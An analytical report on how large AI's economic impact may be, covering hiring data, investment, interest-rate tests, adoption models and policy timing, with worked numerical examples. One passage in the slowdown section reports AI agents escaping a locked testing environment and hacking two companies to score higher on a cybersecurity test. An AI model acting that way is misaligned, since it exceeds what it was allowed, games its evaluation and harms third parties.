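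Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs that AI can help with are largely the ones people can do from home. When occupations are ranked on each measure, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. High exposure to either AI or remote work, taken separately, predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When Lambert and Schindler put both into the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI mostly disappeared. They think new employees are harder to supervise and learn more slowly from a distance, which makes experienced recruits a safer choice.

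Junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, the Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), which fits remote work better than AI as an explanation. The later data fit AI better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by November 2022 the occupations exposed to AI were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, and the gap then kept widening into mid-2026, long after most offices had settled their rules on working from home. The gap also remains when they control for remote work. But Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025 and measure the mix of new hires instead of employment, so the two studies are not quite testing the same thing.

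Both causes may be real. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate, written-down tasks that software could more easily take over.

Other evidence suggests that AI may not be the main cause. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found a similar decline among young workers, but no strong link between the decline and employers' adoption of generative AI. EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment in the United States also rose for young people without degrees, although their work is much less exposed to AI. Temple University (2026) reports a study by the economist Joshua Mask that found no consistent harm to new workers in AI-exposed occupations. Graduates' prospects may already be improving. In the autumn, American employers planned to hire 2.4% fewer graduates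 from the class of 2026, but by spring they planned to hire 5.6% more, according to figures collected in *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They present the gap as a descriptive finding, not a causal estimate.

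Even if AI caused the whole gap, a technology of the decade could have caused it too, because any useful tool may reduce hiring in the few occupations it suits. The absence of wider job losses is slightly better evidence. It counts against the idea that AI is already replacing labour in general, as the models of explosive growth require, but it doesn't rule out that happening later.

### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle pay for most AI data centres. Horwich puts their capital spending at about $200 billion in 2024, and Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* puts it at $380 billion in 2025. Forecasters expect it to double again in 2026 and approach $1 trillion in 2027, which would be nearly a fifth of all private investment in the United States.

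This spending is evidence of what executives and investors expect AI to do. Wachter and Wachter treat it that way and calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the investment planned through 2027. They warn that the companies risk bankruptcy if profits don't follow. Investors can also misjudge the returns on a technology even when they are right about its importance. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid fibre-optic cable for the internet, which became as important as they hoped, but several of the largest went bankrupt.

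Expectations about AI can raise GDP before the technology makes anyone more productive. The American stock market has risen by 80% since ChatGPT's release, and Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, estimates in Horwich's article that people spend an extra 0.5% to 1% of GDP a year because of this new wealth. The direct contribution of data centres is harder to measure. In *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth*, Ovide (2026) reports that some economists credit AI spending with half or more of American growth in 2025 and others with very little. The dispute is about imports. If a company spends $100 on servers and $70 of that goes on imported chips, only $30 counts towards American GDP.

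Despite the AI boom, private investment as a share of GDP has been roughly flat since 2018, because a decline in home building has offset the growth in data centre construction.

Revenue is better evidence because it shows what customers will pay for now. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and passed $20 billion in 2025. *The Business Times* put it above $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion at the end of September. Reuters, also citing a source, reported that Anthropic's was above $65 billion by the end of July. Together, the two companies would take in between $105 billion and $135 billion a year, or around 0.4% of American GDP, although some of that comes from abroad and some from other technology companies that are themselves spending investors' money.

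A technology of the decade could easily earn that much, but its revenue could not keep growing at the same pace for long. If the total tripled every year for three more years, it would reach around $3 trillion, a tenth of the American economy. We may therefore be able to tell level 7 from the higher levels sooner by revenue than by productivity.

### Capability

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that it rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. (The three-hour result for Mythos quoted earlier used a stricter standard of 80% success.) The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth. Newer estimates of the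 doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months.

In early 2026 the horizon reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for a preview of Mythos. METR says estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a tester needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. When a model completes nearly every task, there are so few failures that one or two lucky results can move the estimate by many hours.

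These results are strong evidence that AI is improving quickly, but much weaker evidence of how capable it is, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect much the same benchmark results as *AI 2027* does.

### What interest rates can reveal

Instead of waiting for AI's effects, one can look at what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in an online post and then developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If investors thought either outcome was close, borrowers would have to offer savers more, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. A common textbook version of the relation is

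real interest rate = impatience + expected growth in consumption + yearly chance of extinction.

If people discount the future by 1% a year and expect 2% growth, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%. When Chow and colleagues made their argument, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely to transform the economy within that time or markets were badly underestimating the chance that it would.

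The test is less sensitive than that example suggests, because investors are never certain. Suppose they give a 10% chance to 30% growth starting immediately. If that growth happened, a bond that pays out in ten years would be worth very little to its owner, since everyone would be rich by then. Its price today would fall by just under 10%. Spread over ten years, this raises the interest rate by only about 1 percentage point, and budget deficits or efforts to reduce inflation could raise it as much. If investors expected the boom to start in fifteen years, the ten-year rate would hardly move.

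The expectation of a technology of the century would barely raise interest rates either. Earlier ones left American growth near 2%, so an investor who correctly foresaw another would have little reason to demand a higher rate. The test can only detect a belief that AI will exceed level 8 or kill people on a vast scale.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". This matters if growth brings new goods as well as more of the old ones. Someone who expects medicine to offer twenty extra years of healthy life in the 2040s might save more to afford it, which would push interest rates down. McKay doubts that many households connect a richer economy with being richer themselves. Professional investors might, but unless other investors change their minds sooner, a bet on explosive growth pays out only when the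 winner is already rich or dead.

The latest reading is ambiguous. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators updated monthly, grades the ten-year real interest rate as "mild" evidence of an AI-driven transformation as of 1 July 2026, up from "neutral" in the previous edition. But companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which is also a plausible cause of higher rates. A rise in rates may therefore reflect that spending rather than expectations about the 2040s.

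### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) looked in national statistics for signs that computers were about to make growth accelerate without limit. If they were, productivity growth should rise, as should the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and software instead of to workers, and the share of all capital that consists of information technology. He concluded that such a singularity was not near.

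The Stanford tracker continues this work. It keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests and adds others, such as electricity generation, to make twelve indicators.

| Grade, 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private fixed assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
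| Neutral | Growth of output, of total factor productivity and of labour productivity; total energy use; two measures of how much of a product's price ultimately goes to capital |

Six of the twelve indicators point towards a transformation and none points away, yet the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds "no decisive evidence" because of how it grades them. For each indicator, the researchers estimate a trend from data up to 2019, simulate what would have happened if the trend had gone flat in 2010, and compare recent figures with the simulations. A figure above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% as strong. A series that has climbed steadily since the 1990s can therefore count as strong evidence even if AI has had no effect on it, and both of the strong indicators are simply continuing such a climb.

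Even if nothing had changed and each series followed its simulation, about a fifth of the indicators, or between two and three, would score mild or better by chance. Six did, but three of those overlap because they measure spending on computers or software. The three indicators that measure growth directly are all neutral.

Capital's share of income still deserves attention because it rose further after the tracker's July update. The Tribune reports that labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. We would expect such a fall if machines were replacing workers, but the decline began long before modern AI.

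### How far one observation moves the odds

Bayes' rule quantifies how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. The new probability of each possibility is its old probability times the chance of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true, rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

The starting point is LEAP's expert forecast for 2040, which gives a 30% chance to level 7 or below, 35% to level 8 and 35% to anything above. American productivity grew by between 1.5% and 3% over the past year, an ordinary result that should be fairly likely in every case. It is somewhat less likely if AI will reach level 9 by 2040, because growth might already have begun to accelerate. The chances in the third column are illustrative.

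| AI's level in 2040 | Before | Chance of the observation | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | 30% | 70% | 0.210 | 33% |
| 8 | 35% | 65% | 0.228 | 36% |
| 9 or above | 35% | 55% | 0.193 | 31% |

A full year of national statistics changes each probability by at most about four points. Someone who thinks the J-curve hides AI's early effects would put 65% in all three rows and wouldn't change their estimate at all. The values in the third column depend on what capable AI would do to the economy, which economists disagree about, so two of them could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same statistics.

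Now suppose instead that productivity grew by an average of 5% a year for five years. The chance of such a boom might be 0.1% at level 7 or below, 1% at level 8 and 10% at level 9 or above. A boom would raise the probability of level 9 or above from 35% to 90%. Five years without one would lower it only to 33%, because even a technology of the millennium would probably not produce a boom so early. A few years of data could therefore provide strong evidence for a very large impact, but strong evidence against one would take much longer to build up.

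Several years of sustained productivity growth would therefore do the most to raise the odds of level 9 or above. The best measure is annual total factor productivity, because it leaves out the effect of building data centres. For telling level 7 from level 8, it would be more useful to know whether productivity rises fastest in the industries that use AI most, excluding those that sell it. Two faster signals are the share of working hours that involve AI and the amount that customers outside the technology industry spend on it. If both stopped growing for two or three years while the models kept improving, level 7 would become much more likely.

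## Should governments act before the scale is known?

Current data are consistent with AI being either a technology of the decade or the early stage of something much larger, and that may remain true for years. In the meantime, a government could make the mistake of restricting AI that turns out to have modest effects, or of failing to prepare for very large ones.

### Two ways to be wrong

The cost of restricting AI too early is spread thinly. Suppose AI adds 0.7 percentage points a year to growth and new rules delay it by a year. A $30 trillion economy would then be about $210 billion a year smaller than it would otherwise have been, or roughly $600 for each American. Few people would connect that loss with the rules. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that nobody can count the innovations that researchers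 never pursued. (Their report comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

Preparing too late does more concentrated damage. Some workers would lose their jobs before a retraining scheme existed, and some people would be harmed by systems that nobody had tested properly. Sarma and colleagues call such harms vivid and attributable, and think they get more attention than the costs of regulation as a result. That may be true after a disaster, but before one, a politician who pays for preparations that may never be needed can expect little thanks. It therefore isn't obvious which mistake governments are more inclined to make.

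A government could make both mistakes. It might forbid chatbots to give medical advice and also employ nobody who can test a new model. It could also prepare without restricting anyone, for instance by hiring people who can test new models. People arguing about whether to "act" often treat restriction and preparation as the same thing, although their drawbacks are very different.

### Collingridge's dilemma

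David Collingridge described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but doesn't know what needs changing. By the time the need is obvious, he wrote, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) describes this as a knowledge problem early on and a power problem later.

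In 1905, for example, a city could have laid out its new districts for either trams or cars at little extra cost, but nobody knew how many people would drive. By 1960 that was clear, but people had already built their homes, shops and workplaces around the car.

A late response to some technologies may not work at all. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in an automated trading tool that many firms use. Losses could spread from firm to firm so quickly that regulators would have to act on limited information, before the harm had fully appeared. If they waited to learn more, they might be too late to prevent it.

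Collingridge's main answer to the dilemma was to keep technologies flexible, so that people could still correct them after learning about their effects. A hospital could keep enough trained staff to work without its AI system, for example, and a ministry could avoid contracts that tie it to one supplier. This advice is useful even to a government with no idea how large AI's impact will be. But flexibility costs money, and a company that pays for it may lose customers to one that doesn't.

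A bad rule can be as hard to remove as a bad technology once companies have spent money complying with it and officials have built careers enforcing it.

### What waiting is worth

Economists measure the gain from delaying a decision that is hard to reverse, which they call the option value of waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) analysed it for the development of natural land, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied it to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

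Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and is equally likely to be worth 180 or 60. Its expected value is 120, so building it now brings an expected profit of 20. If the owner can learn the true value by waiting a year, she will build only if it is 180, which gives her a 50% chance of a profit of 80, or 40 on average. Even if the delay reduces that by 5%, waiting is worth 38, nearly twice as much as building now. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms should adopt AI, states the general rule that a positive expected profit is usually not enough to justify an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff.

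This argument is often used against early regulation, but it can also support it. The factory owner can keep her options open by doing nothing. If a government does nothing, companies go on deploying AI, and some of that deployment may be impossible to undo. In Arrow and Fisher's case, developing the land was the irreversible step, so the option value favoured leaving it undeveloped. For AI, the same reasoning favours restraining deployment until more is known if deployment is harder to reverse than regulation, and holding off on rules if the opposite is true.

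Climate economists have a similar problem, because countries can't recover money spent on clean power stations and can't easily remove carbon dioxide from the air. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while acting early can be best if learning is slow and a tipping point may be near. Realistic estimates for the climate usually favour early action, but that result doesn't transfer directly to AI. Evidence about what AI models can do arrives every few months, while evidence about their effect on the economy takes years, so the best time to act may differ from one risk to another.

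Waiting also has no option value if the government won't be able to act later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites research on what makes a delay a genuine option: a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss, and a decision still to make. A government without experts or legal powers may meet none of these conditions. Winter and Bullock conclude in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to make radical efforts now to keep their later choices open. Firms can take a similar middle course by running a small pilot, which lets them learn without committing to a full deployment.

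### Three models of adoption

Economists have built formal models of how fast a risky technology should spread. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about how people discover harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors that switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more powerful the technology has become. People learn about the risk just from the passage of time, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

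In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster has a 5% chance of striking each year, and half of the sectors using the technology will then be stuck with it. A sector that switches to the technology at the start therefore has a 0.5% chance of getting stuck each year (0.20 × 0.05 × 0.5). In the safest sector, the damage would cancel out everything the sector produced from then on. With output growing by 2% a year and future output discounted by 4%, that loss is worth 50 years of present output. The expected yearly loss from switching is 0.5% of that, or a quarter of a year's output, so at the start even the safest sector should switch only if the new technology is at least 25% more productive than the old one. This threshold falls with each year that passes without a disaster, to about 17% after nine years and 12% after eighteen.

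Adoption should therefore be gradual. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, it should take about 40 years to reach every sector. If it improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60.

In the model, a faster-improving technology reaches its first sectors earlier, after about nine years instead of eighteen, but takes longer to reach the most dangerous ones. In those sectors, the damage would be five times what the sector produces, a net loss of four times its output. The damage grows with the technology, so at a 4% discount rate the present value of that loss is 4 / (0.04 − 0.026), or about 286 years of output, if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and 4 / (0.04 − 0.038), or 2,000 years, if it improves by 3.8%. Delaying the benefit by a few years loses little of its value, because it keeps growing for so long.

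The decades-long timescales in these results shouldn't be taken as advice about AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two technologies start out equally productive, so switching brings no gain at first. Their equations also work only while growth stays below the discount rate, here 4%, so they can't describe explosive growth.

Their more durable finding is that a company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too soon. In one version of the example, where firms in the most dangerous sector bear a little under half of the damage, the technology reaches every sector 12 to 19 years too early. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this, but a uniform tax may not, because it can't change the order in which sectors adopt, and the most harmful use may also be the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous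 for democracy but lucrative for social media companies.

If the damage from a technology is smaller than what it produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more quickly rather than more slowly, although adoption should still be gradual. Faster adoption may also be best if rules can prevent misuse without blocking useful applications, or if people have to use the technology to discover its harms.

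*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models that last possibility with two periods. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. In the table below, AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and does damage of 3 if it is harmful. The second period counts 90% as much as the first. The last three columns show how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period.

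| Chance that AI is harmful | If nobody can learn about harm | If use reveals harm and adoption is reversible | If use reveals harm and adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | All | All | 59% |
| 35% | None | All | 46% |
| 45% | None | All | None |

In the 45% row with reversible adoption, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.35 (1 − 0.45 × 3). Everyone then knows whether AI is harmful and can stop using it if it is. The 55% chance that it is safe is worth 0.55 × 0.9, or about 0.50, which is more than the expected loss, so AI is worth adopting. If nobody could stop, the loss would continue into the second period, and it would be better not to adopt AI.

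Gans argues for rapid adoption on the grounds that people have to use AI widely to learn about its harm. His argument fails if researchers can find the harm in a laboratory, though he doubts that they always can. Laboratory tests can show that a chatbot writes good essays, but not how schools and pupils will respond over several years.

Gans's model also assumes that full use reveals any harm within one period and that society can tolerate the damage done in the meantime. Those assumptions suit an AI scribe that makes mistakes in doctors' notes, but not a system that could help someone make a biological weapon, where the first clear evidence might be an epidemic. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends many small experiments, which would limit the damage from harms that show up in use. Under a similar proposal in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and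 Teles, 2023), the regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then uses the results to approve the system or withdraw it.

In both models, the government learns whatever there is to learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, assume instead that the developer learns in private and that the government doesn't know what the developer might discover, or how fast. The developer is also willing to take more risk than the government, and nobody can undo research. They find that the rule with the best worst-case result is a fixed fee to take part plus a hard limit on how far development can go.

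Suppose a company will continue if it is at least 60% sure that its technology is safe, while the government would want 90%. A tax on each further step might raise the company's threshold to 75%. But if its evidence makes it 76% sure, it will still continue. A technology whose dangers are rare and extreme produces this kind of evidence, because the company's confidence keeps growing until the disaster happens. A hard limit stops the company however confident it has become. Below the limit, the company pays the same fee whether it stops or continues, so the fee doesn't discourage it from stopping if it gets bad news.

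The limit would be unnecessary if the company had to pay for all the harm it caused, since it would then want what the government wants, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. A government confident about what developers would learn could also do better than a rule designed for the worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that if regulators are learning too, the limit should move with the regulators' own assessment of safety, which makes their expertise more valuable. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh (2026) extends the argument to learning through both use and time, and finds that a limit on the speed of expansion works best. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds uncertainty about how much a given amount of research will improve safety.

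If these models are roughly correct, no single speed of government action can be right for all AI. For each use, a government would have to ask whether harm shows up over time, during use, or only inside the company, and whether people could stop using it.

### What the odds imply

A simple calculation shows how much the decision depends on AI's scale. It uses the odds that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for 2040: 30% for level 7 or below, 35% for level 8 and 35% for level 9 or above. The losses are illustrative. An unprepared society loses nothing at level 7 or below, 20 at level 8 and 60 at level 9 or above. Measures taken now cost 10 whatever the level and halve the losses.

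| | Level 7 or below (30%) | Level 8 (35%) | Level 9 or above (35%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 20 | 40 | 24 |
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 60 | 28 |

An AI at level 9 could be almost entirely beneficial, so the 60 is an average over good and bad outcomes.

Acting now is better by 4. The choice makes no difference at level 8, so the result depends on the other two columns. Acting now wastes 10 if AI is modest (level 7 or below) and saves 20 if it is very large (level 9 or above), so it is worthwhile if the very large outcome is at least half as likely as the modest one. If the probability of level 8 stays at 35%, acting now breaks even when the probability of level 9 or above is about 22%. The superforecasters' estimate of 31.5% is also above that.

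Changing the losses can easily reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Act now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 28 | Act |
| Worst-case loss is 30, not 60 | 18.75 | 17.5 | Wait |
| Worst-case loss is 600 | 118.5 | 217 | Act |
| Measures cost 5 | 19 | 28 | Act |
| Measures cost 20 | 34 | 28 | Wait |
| Measures cost 10, 15 or 30, rising with AI's level | 32.75 | 28 | Wait |
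| Clear evidence always arrives before the harm | 24 | 21 | Wait |
| The same, but late measures cost 20 | 24 | 24.5 | Act |

Acting and waiting break even when the worst-case loss is about 37, or when the cost of acting is 14. A government could fully accept the experts' odds and still be right to wait if the available measures were expensive enough.

Waiting for evidence is better than acting now if the chance of a clear warning before the harm is above 57%, assuming that late measures cost no more than early ones and work just as well. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to doubt that assumption. If delay doubles the cost of the measures, acting now is slightly better even if a warning is certain.

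It matters whether "acting" means restriction or preparation, as the row in which costs rise with AI's level shows. The more useful AI turns out to be, the more people lose when governments restrict it, while a team of government testers costs about the same at any level. The expert odds therefore support cheap preparation much more clearly than broad restrictions.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement called "We Must Act Now". Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, *We Must Act Now* (2026).

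Lichtenberg (2026) reproduces three points in *We are driving in the fog*. The first is that AI "may become radically more powerful" over the next ten years. The second is that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, bringing risks such as large-scale job losses as well as major gains in living standards. The third is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

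Daron Acemoglu signed, although his estimate of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest. The two are consistent because the first two points are only about what may or could happen, and the third is a call for research and institutions that doesn't name a policy. In the example above, someone who put the chance of level 9 or above at only 5%, and the chance of level 7 or below at 60%, would still expect an unprepared society to lose 10 on average. Measures that halved the loss would be worth up to 5.

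Acemoglu's reason for signing has little to do with scale. In the press release, he calls for "redirecting" AI to benefit workers and society. A technology that adds little to productivity can still take people's jobs, so someone who expects modest gains may care a lot about what companies design AI to do. Lichtenberg also reports that recent advances have made Acemoglu more worried about disruption in the near term.

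The statement's general wording let many people sign it, but also limits what it can prove. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* notes that the statement contains no specific measures or timelines. Signatories who agree with every sentence could still disagree on any actual bill. Some also work for AI companies, including Jeff Dean of Google and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and Korinek is on leave at Anthropic. They know the technology well, but their employers have an interest in which guardrails governments choose.

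The statement is good evidence that concern about AI's economic effects has spread well beyond people who expect explosive growth, but much weaker evidence about how fast those effects will arrive. Korinek argues in the press release that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt and AI may give them only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". That conclusion holds for any preparation that takes longer than the warning. But the estimate of a few years is a forecast, and Cunningham, another organiser, compares the present situation to driving in fog.

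### The case for restraint

Delay deprives people of real benefits even if nobody can identify those people. If AI would have helped to cure a disease next year and a rule postpones the cure by two years, some patients will die in between. Acemoglu and Lensman's point that delay loses little of the benefit when it lasts for a very long time doesn't help those patients. It applies to society's total welfare over centuries, and only if people in the distant future count for nearly as much as people alive today.

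Uncertainty about future rules can also deter inventors. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. The effect can therefore be large, but we don't know from this finding whether the missing implants would have been safe, or whether patients gained or lost.

Established companies may gain from regulation meant to control them. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.025% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends half. Sarma and colleagues warn that such costs, together with barriers to open-source development, could concentrate power in a few leading laboratories. Governments can reduce the problem by exempting small firms or by setting duties according to what a system can do. However, a small firm may build a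 dangerous system, and testing what a system can do is expensive.

Early rules may also address the wrong problem. A law that stopped AI models from analysing malicious software, for example, would hinder some attackers but also the security staff who defend hospitals and banks. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) notes that early attempts to regulate cyber activities sometimes overreached. The usual answer is to write rules that expire or that officials must review. This is sensible, but legislators can renew a bad rule out of habit, and companies may not invest in complying with one they expect to expire.

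These objections apply most strongly to broad restrictions on AI meant to prevent harms that are still hypothetical. They are much weaker against collecting data, training officials or testing models, since none of these has to delay a useful product. But a government that only observes may lack the power to act on what it learns. Some preparations, including new benefit systems and the laws they require, also take years, and job losses could come faster. Sarma and colleagues, who take the harms of over-regulation seriously, still argue that governments should build the capacity to respond before they need it.

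The hardest objection to answer is that a small chance of catastrophe can justify almost anything. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss of 10 million is an expected loss of 1,000, far larger than anything in the tables above. Similarly, in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, any chance of large irreversible damage lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small. Opponents of early regulation can use the same reasoning, since regulation might drive development into secret military projects or hold back the drug that would have stopped a future pandemic. If each side can name a remote catastrophe, the argument favours whichever side invents the larger expected loss.

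The case for preparing doesn't depend on such numbers. In the example, acting was worthwhile with a worst-case loss of 60, only three times the loss at level 8, because the experts consider level 9 or above about as likely as level 8. For true catastrophes, a government can consider how much a particular measure would reduce the risk as well as how bad the outcome would be. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 and a measure would itself cause a loss of 10, the measure has to lower the probability of the catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Its supporters should have to explain how it would do that. Having laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA might reduce the risk that much, but licensing every company that uses a chatbot almost certainly wouldn't.

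## Should AI development be slowed while the scale is unknown?

A government or company can slow deployment, by holding back a finished model or limiting who may use it, or slow development, by delaying the training of more capable models. Slower deployment, like slow adoption, gives workers time to adjust but does little about a system that causes damage while its makers are still testing it. For example, a rule about releases would not have stopped OpenAI's AI agents from escaping a locked testing environment and hacking into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI revealed the incident on 21 July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

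Knowing AI's scale wouldn't settle whether to slow it down. If its impact is larger, delay postpones larger benefits, but mistakes also do more harm. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, points out that AI is most likely to threaten human survival in the same circumstances in which it would raise living standards most.

Suppose delaying AI by a year forgoes benefits worth 10 units and lowers the chance of losing 1,000 units from 5% to 3%. The delay reduces the expected loss by 20 units, so it is worthwhile. If AI were ten times as important, the delay would forgo 100 units and reduce the expected loss by 200, so it would still be worthwhile. The scale of AI changes the decision only if the benefits and the dangers grow at different rates.

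### Growth against survival

In Jones's first model, advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance that it kills everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

The right-hand side is 10. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each, so the left-hand side starts at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. When it reaches 10, society should stop.

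How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. At *γ* = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, while at *γ* = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If *γ* is 2, well-being is 6 today and death counts as 0, then doubling consumption raises well-being to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and no increase can raise it above 7.

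| *γ* | How long to use the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side falls to 5 and society should never start, whatever the value of *γ*. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the table shows how sensitive the answer is, not how much risk is acceptable.

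In his second model, society chooses once between adopting AI, with a one-off risk of extinction, and doing without it, with growth continuing at 2% a year. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
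| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At *γ* = 2, infinite wealth would raise well-being only from 6 to 7, so it justifies at most a one-in-seven (about 14%) chance of death. Ordinary growth would eventually bring much of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

Jones finds the results for *γ* = 1 unappealing because they imply that infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. With the higher values used in much of the economic literature, the decision depends mostly on whether AI lengthens lives. Extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and they offset the risk of death directly. In a talk, Jones (2025) said that each person dies either of cancer or of AI, and that only the total risk matters.

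Under that reasoning, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. In his model, caring more about future generations lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it above 90% in one example where AI does, because future generations would live longer too.

Neither of Jones's models accounts for making AI safer by waiting. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can't be lowered further, and only then compare it with the cutoffs. A cutoff of 27% therefore doesn't justify running a 27% risk if two years of research could halve it. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the analysis to pauses, and a 2025 correction to his code showed that pausing is best in some cases.

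Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also estimates how much it is worth spending to reduce the risk. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones calculates that if the danger is spread over twenty years, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his full model, at least 1% of GDP, or about $300 billion a year for the United States, is justified even if future generations count for nothing. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

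Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right figure was. It may be harder to find $300 billion worth of work that would lower the risk.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

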